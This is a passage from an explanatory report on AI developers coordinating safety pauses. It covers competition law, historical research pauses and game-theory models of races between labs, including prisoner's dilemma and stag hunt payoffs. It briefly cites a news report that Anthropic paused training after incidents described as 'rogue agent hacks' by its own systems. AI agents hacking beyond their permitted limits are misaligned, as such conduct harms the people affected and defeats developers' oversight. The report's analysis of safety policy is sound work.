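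Congress may not agree to an exemption. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as saying "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside competition law. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

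The Department of Justice already has a way to give such guidance. A company can describe a plan in advance and ask whether the department would challenge it. In July 2020 the department told six drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments for COVID-19. AI developers could submit a draft pause agreement in the same way. A favourable answer would lower the risk of a government lawsuit, but subscribers could still sue. Only a law could reliably prevent those suits, which is a good reason to prefer a pause that the government imposes on every developer.

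### The recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75

Biologists coordinated a pause when they first learned to combine DNA from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or combine bacteria with tumour viruses. Scientists seem to have complied, although many disliked the request and nobody could enforce it.

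The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, though the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded. The feared disasters didn't happen, and the agency later relaxed the rules.

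The biologists' pause covered a short list of experiments in a field with few laboratories and hardly any commercial competition. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. AI developers would be stopping work that already brings in billions of dollars, so they have more reason to cheat and to suspect each other of cheating. The biologists also had a clear idea of how to use the pause, and spent it working out which laboratory precautions each type of experiment required.

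### The bird-flu research pause, 2012–13

Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that someone might copy the work. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would pause such experiments for 60 days.

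The pause lasted just over a year. Governments needed longer than 60 days to review their rules, and the researchers had not set a precise condition for starting again. The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013 for countries that had settled their safety rules, but those with American funding had to wait for new guidelines from the US government.

The pause didn't stop scientific journals from publishing the original experiments in May and June 2012, and it didn't end the dispute. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and that pause lasted until December 2017. An AI company's six-week pause can likewise become much longer if the company hasn't decided what evidence would let it resume. Rivals that expect this will be less willing to join.

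### The vaccine makers' pledge, September 2020

Russia approved a COVID-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020. Its developers had given it to 76 people in early trials and had not completed a large trial. On 8 September, the heads of nine Western vaccine makers promised not to seek approval for their own vaccines until large trials had shown that they were safe and effective. The nine included Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson.

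There is little evidence that the pledge was a reply to Russia, though the dates make it look like one. The pledge didn't mention Russia, and press reports at the time mainly connected it with fears that President Trump would push American regulators to approve a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The Russian decision may have added to the worry about rushed vaccines.

The companies' pledge set a condition but no date, so it didn't delay a company whose trial went quickly. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied for American authorisation on 20 November, after a trial with about 44,000 participants, and received it three weeks later. Moderna's vaccine followed within a week. The companies gave up little by making the pledge, because American regulators already expected large trials. For the same reason, the pledge was less likely than a new restriction to raise problems under competition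 law.

The pledge had no apparent effect on Russia, which went on giving people Sputnik V. In February 2021 *The Lancet* published early results from a large trial that put the vaccine's effectiveness at 91.6%, although some scientists questioned the data. Even if the figure was right, the Russian government did not know it when it approved the vaccine in August 2020.

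## How does each response change what other developers do?

Russia used its vaccine despite the Western companies' pledge, but AI developers watch each other closely and often adjust what they do. One developer's response to an unsafe rival can therefore also affect companies outside the dispute. Researchers have studied these effects with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models leave out most of what happens in a real company, but they help identify what makes carelessness spread.

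### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- s is the team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
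- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds another team's success.

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. When enmity (e) is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

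A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all its precautions. So skill usually decides the race when capabilities range up to 10, but a reckless team can beat a much more skilful one when they range only up to 0.5.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs x/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

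s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With µ set to 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so can knowing more about the teams' capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2. If neither knows its own or the other's capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the chance is about 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

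Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can reduce the danger rather than increase it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits a race to a single decisive invention better than a market where several companies sell chatbots and each product can hurt people.

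### What later models change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, each lab gets the full commercial benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan assumed a gloomy scenario in which three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the comparisons matter more than the exact percentages. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. If three labs follow a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, the chance falls from 75% to 6%, and the most dangerous period of development lasts 69 months instead of 18.

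The labs in Gan's model choose their research effort only once, while the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so even a selfish firm has some reason to slow down.

If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable, but permanent racing by both firms no longer is, because one of them could gain by slowing down. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. But if safety research has already fallen far behind, the leader may keep racing even when the danger is high.

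In this model, information about rivals can also help sustain restraint, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so learning about a close rival can only tempt them to cut safety. A firm that can hide a new AI system for a long time before deploying it can build a large lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough.

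In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) used an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart. They found that detecting a rival's actions faster can still tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop, both race until disaster, even if neither is a fanatic.

People may also respond to their position in the race more than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with AI models as players, an unsafe choice always paid more in that round but raised the player's risk of losing everything at the end. Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, but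 the planned comparison between risk levels found no clear effect. A volunteer playing a short game has much less to lose than an AI company, but the result is a reason to be careful about telling companies that they are behind.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Whether a careful company can expect others to join it depends on what they would gain by cheating. Each cell in the following table lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

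| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer is careless** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A careless developer gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival is careless. Each developer therefore does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

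Now suppose that lawsuits and lost customers reduce the payoff for cheating on a careful rival from 5 to 2:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer is careless** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The developer now wants to be careful if the rival is, and careless if the rival is careless. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from care and 2p + (1 − p) from carelessness, so it should be careful if p is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would do better by being careless even if it were certain the rival would be careful.

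The AI employees who signed the open letter in July 2026 acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. Some leaders of AI companies have described something closer to a stag hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei agreed. A company in a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, would want to continue while the others stopped. These statements aren't binding, but if the two men meant them, their main problem is trusting competitors to pause too.

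Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five factors that make cooperation likelier:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will be careful.
- **Shared upside:** companies gain a lot if all of them are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses little if the others turn out to be careless.
- **Low advantage:** a careless company gains little at the expense of careful ones.
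- **Shared downside:** companies lose a lot if all of them are careless.

Small changes in payoffs can affect whether a company chooses to be careful. If the careful company in the stag hunt gets 0.5 instead of 0 when its rival is careless, perhaps because some customers stay with it for its safety, it needs only a 33% chance that the rival will be careful to justify being careful itself. A close race raises the chance it needs, because a small amount of cheating can then decide who leads.

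### When the game repeats

AI companies compete again with every new model, so a company that cheats this year may be worse off for it later. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both developers are careful until one cheats, after which both are careless forever. Each developer gives a weight w to a payoff one round later, so if w is 0.5, a payoff next round counts half as much as the same payoff now.

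Permanent care is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − w). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w / (1 − w). Care is at least as good if:

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.8, care is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9.

Managers give less weight to future consequences if they are impatient or think the race may soon end. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the situation more like a game played once, because the winner might gain an irreversible lead. A company that expects this has less reason to fear retaliation.

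This calculation assumes that developers always notice cheating and never imagine it. Suppose instead that in each round of mutual care there is a 10% chance that one developer wrongly accuses the other and triggers permanent retaliation. The weight needed to deter cheating rises only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.56 (0.5 / 0.9), but mutual care has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten rounds (0.9^10), and a mistake will eventually end it. At a weight of 0.8, the value of being careful falls from 15 to about 12.1.

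Forgiveness works better, with the developers being careless for only two rounds after an accusation and then returning to being careful. At the same weight and error rate, care is then worth about 13.7 and cheating about 13.5, so the shorter punishment is just enough to deter cheating. On average, the developers are careful for ten rounds out of every twelve. One careless round would not deter cheating even without false accusations, because the cheat would gain 2 at once and lose only 1.6 later.

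Missed cheating changes the incentives more than false accusations do. If each act of cheating has a 50% chance of being detected and there are no false accusations, permanent retaliation deters cheating only when developers give future payoffs a weight of at least about 0.67. If the chance of detection is 25%, the weight must be at least 0.8.

### How rivals may react to each response

In these games, a developer punishes a careless rival by becoming careless itself. A real developer does much the same when it lowers its safeguards to match a rival's, but the rival keeps what it gained by moving first, and the public bears the extra risk. Matching can even help the rival, which no longer looks worse than everyone else. Any customers leaving the rival over safety would have fewer places to go. The next company to consider cutting a safeguard would learn that others will probably follow before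 the criticism does much harm.

A published threat to match a rival's weaker safeguards could in theory deter the rival, but only if the rival would suffer if the threat were carried out. OpenAI's competitor clause gives a careless company little to fear, since that company may not care how well OpenAI's filters work. Losing customers or facing a regulator would hurt it more, and neither requires other developers to weaken their safeguards.

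Reporting can supply that kind of punishment if rivals expect it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 2 by cheating on a careful rival. If half of cheating is discovered, the penalty must exceed 4 to outweigh the gain on average. But companies that expect competitors to report everything they find may publish fewer test results and incident reports. If only a quarter of cheating were then discovered, the penalty would have to exceed 8. Disclosure rules make such hiding harder. A reporting company can also avoid encouraging it by treating a rival that disclosed its own fault more gently than one that concealed it.

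Insiders who speak up make cheating harder to hide, even when competitors publish little. In the repeated game, raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% lowers the weight a company must place on future payoffs from 0.8 to about 0.67, so less patient companies also have a reason to be careful. A company that drives out its critics makes it harder for rivals to tell whether it is keeping its promises.

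Private warnings mainly reduce mistakes. A developer that asks a rival about a suspicious result before accusing it gives the rival a chance to explain, so fewer false alarms lead to retaliation. The rival also learns that disclosing a problem will not automatically lead to a public attack.

A public warning reaches other competitors as well as the rival's customers. If it emphasises how powerful the rival's model is, companies that are behind may decide they have to hurry. The experiment suggests that such a message could make them less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader also takes more risks when it learns that a competitor is close. A warning about a missing filter or a skipped test gives competitors less reason to speed up than one about a leap in capability.

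Help can encourage risk-taking even if every company gets it. Gan tested the effect of making safety research 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63% if labs had kept their speed, but it fell only to 66% because they put more computing power into capability research. In the cases Gan tried with more productive safety research, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the benefit. By this estimate, sharing better safety methods is still worthwhile, but a developer should expect a smaller benefit than tests of the methods alone would suggest.

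A rival can exploit a pause or copy it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 on their payoff scale if it keeps racing. If it slows until its rival catches up, it gets about 0.370 when the rival then slows too, and 0.340 when it has to resume racing. Slowing therefore risks a loss of 0.005 for a possible gain of about 0.025, so a chance of about 17% that the rival will follow is enough to justify it. The example uses invented values for profit and danger, but it supports Irving's argument for pausing first and resuming if nobody follows.

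Gan is less optimistic. In the baseline case of Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three labs doesn't change the others' speed. A large slowdown makes them slow down only partway, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all three would.

Two pauses in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. This pause followed two incidents involving Anthropic's own systems, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026),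 so it may have had little to do with OpenAI's decision. Still, neither company responded to the other's pause by abandoning its own precautions.

### Do companies race to the top?

Amodei believes that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to improve their safety. For example, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

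As a chief executive, he has a reason to believe his account, but other evidence supports parts of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Anthropic says some companies have also introduced filters against biological weapons similar to its own, and that voluntary frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and Europe.

Staff can also put pressure on a company by leaving. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left by August 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed if OpenAI had not paused. Customers can push companies toward safety or toward more capable products. Nolan saw OpenAI and Anthropic competing to look more attuned to safety while trying not to lose customers to a more capable product.

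Developers have a worse record of copying each other's more burdensome practices. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's, and companies that copied the idea of a framework did not all promise equally strong safeguards. Anthropic has also admitted that its capability thresholds mostly failed to create agreement about when others should act.

Companies that copy a leader's safeguards may also copy its decision to drop one. Williams and Freund feared this would happen when Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause.

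Competition therefore seems better at spreading practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt than at getting every company to accept a long delay. Amodei has not relied on competition alone, and by November he was also asking for laws that would bind companies that don't want to copy Anthropic.

### The case for cooperating

Cooperation can serve each company's own interests, since a disaster at one would hurt the others too. Companies also have technical knowledge that governments lack, and they can start before a legislature agrees on anything. Askell and colleagues add that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on price, speed and quality. In his September plan, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law requires it.

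In Gan's model, if all the labs voluntarily adopted the same slower speed, each could gain by speeding up again, so the agreement would not last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such an agreement when the danger is high enough, because they can watch each other and retaliate. Whether cooperation works among real companies depends largely on how badly each thinks a disaster would hurt it, and on whether it would notice a rival cheating in time. Embedded evaluators help companies detect cheating, but they can't make executives take the danger seriously.

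### The case for competing

A careful company that slows down may leave the most important decisions to a careless one. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. The argument is especially strong if the race has a single winner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with perfect safety does no good if it loses.

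Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 30% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Its rival has a 70% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The total chance of disaster is 29.5%. If the careful developer cuts its precautions, its chance of causing a disaster if it wins rises to 20%, but its chance of winning doubles to 60%. The total chance of disaster falls slightly, to 28%.

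This small benefit disappears if the rival responds by cutting its own precautions. If the rival's disaster risk rises to 50% and the two companies then have equal chances of winning, the total risk rises to 35%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection to racing between countries. It argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain.

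The size of the prize also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a country as receiving 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0.1, a safe defeat is worth 0.9, so a country has little reason to accept much more danger to win. If W is close to 1, racing looks far more attractive. People who favour competing tend to think W is large, particularly if an authoritarian government is likely to win. Amodei also fears that outcome, but he wants American companies to slow down together.

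### The case for escalating

Outside pressure can change what every company gains from carelessness, including companies that don't trust each other. In their July open letter, AI employees appealed to the American government. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, among the signatories. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who also signed, compared a rapid acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and told Axios that companies had to coordinate to survive.

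The drug industry provides some support for this view. Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. A developer that reports a rival can help create the same pressure in AI, if someone acts on the report.

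Critics reply that governments may regulate badly. A rule can protect large companies from new competitors, and a poorly designed one can increase the danger. Companies may move to a country with weaker rules, and an American law doesn't bind a Chinese developer. Governments also have economic reasons to hesitate, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

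What the government requires also matters. In Gan's model, audits like those in the White House accord can make each lab's work safer, but they don't slow the race, because a lab still gains just as much by moving faster. When every lab in the model had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on research speed reduced it to 6%. Steven Adler similarly told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the extra time to prevent harm.
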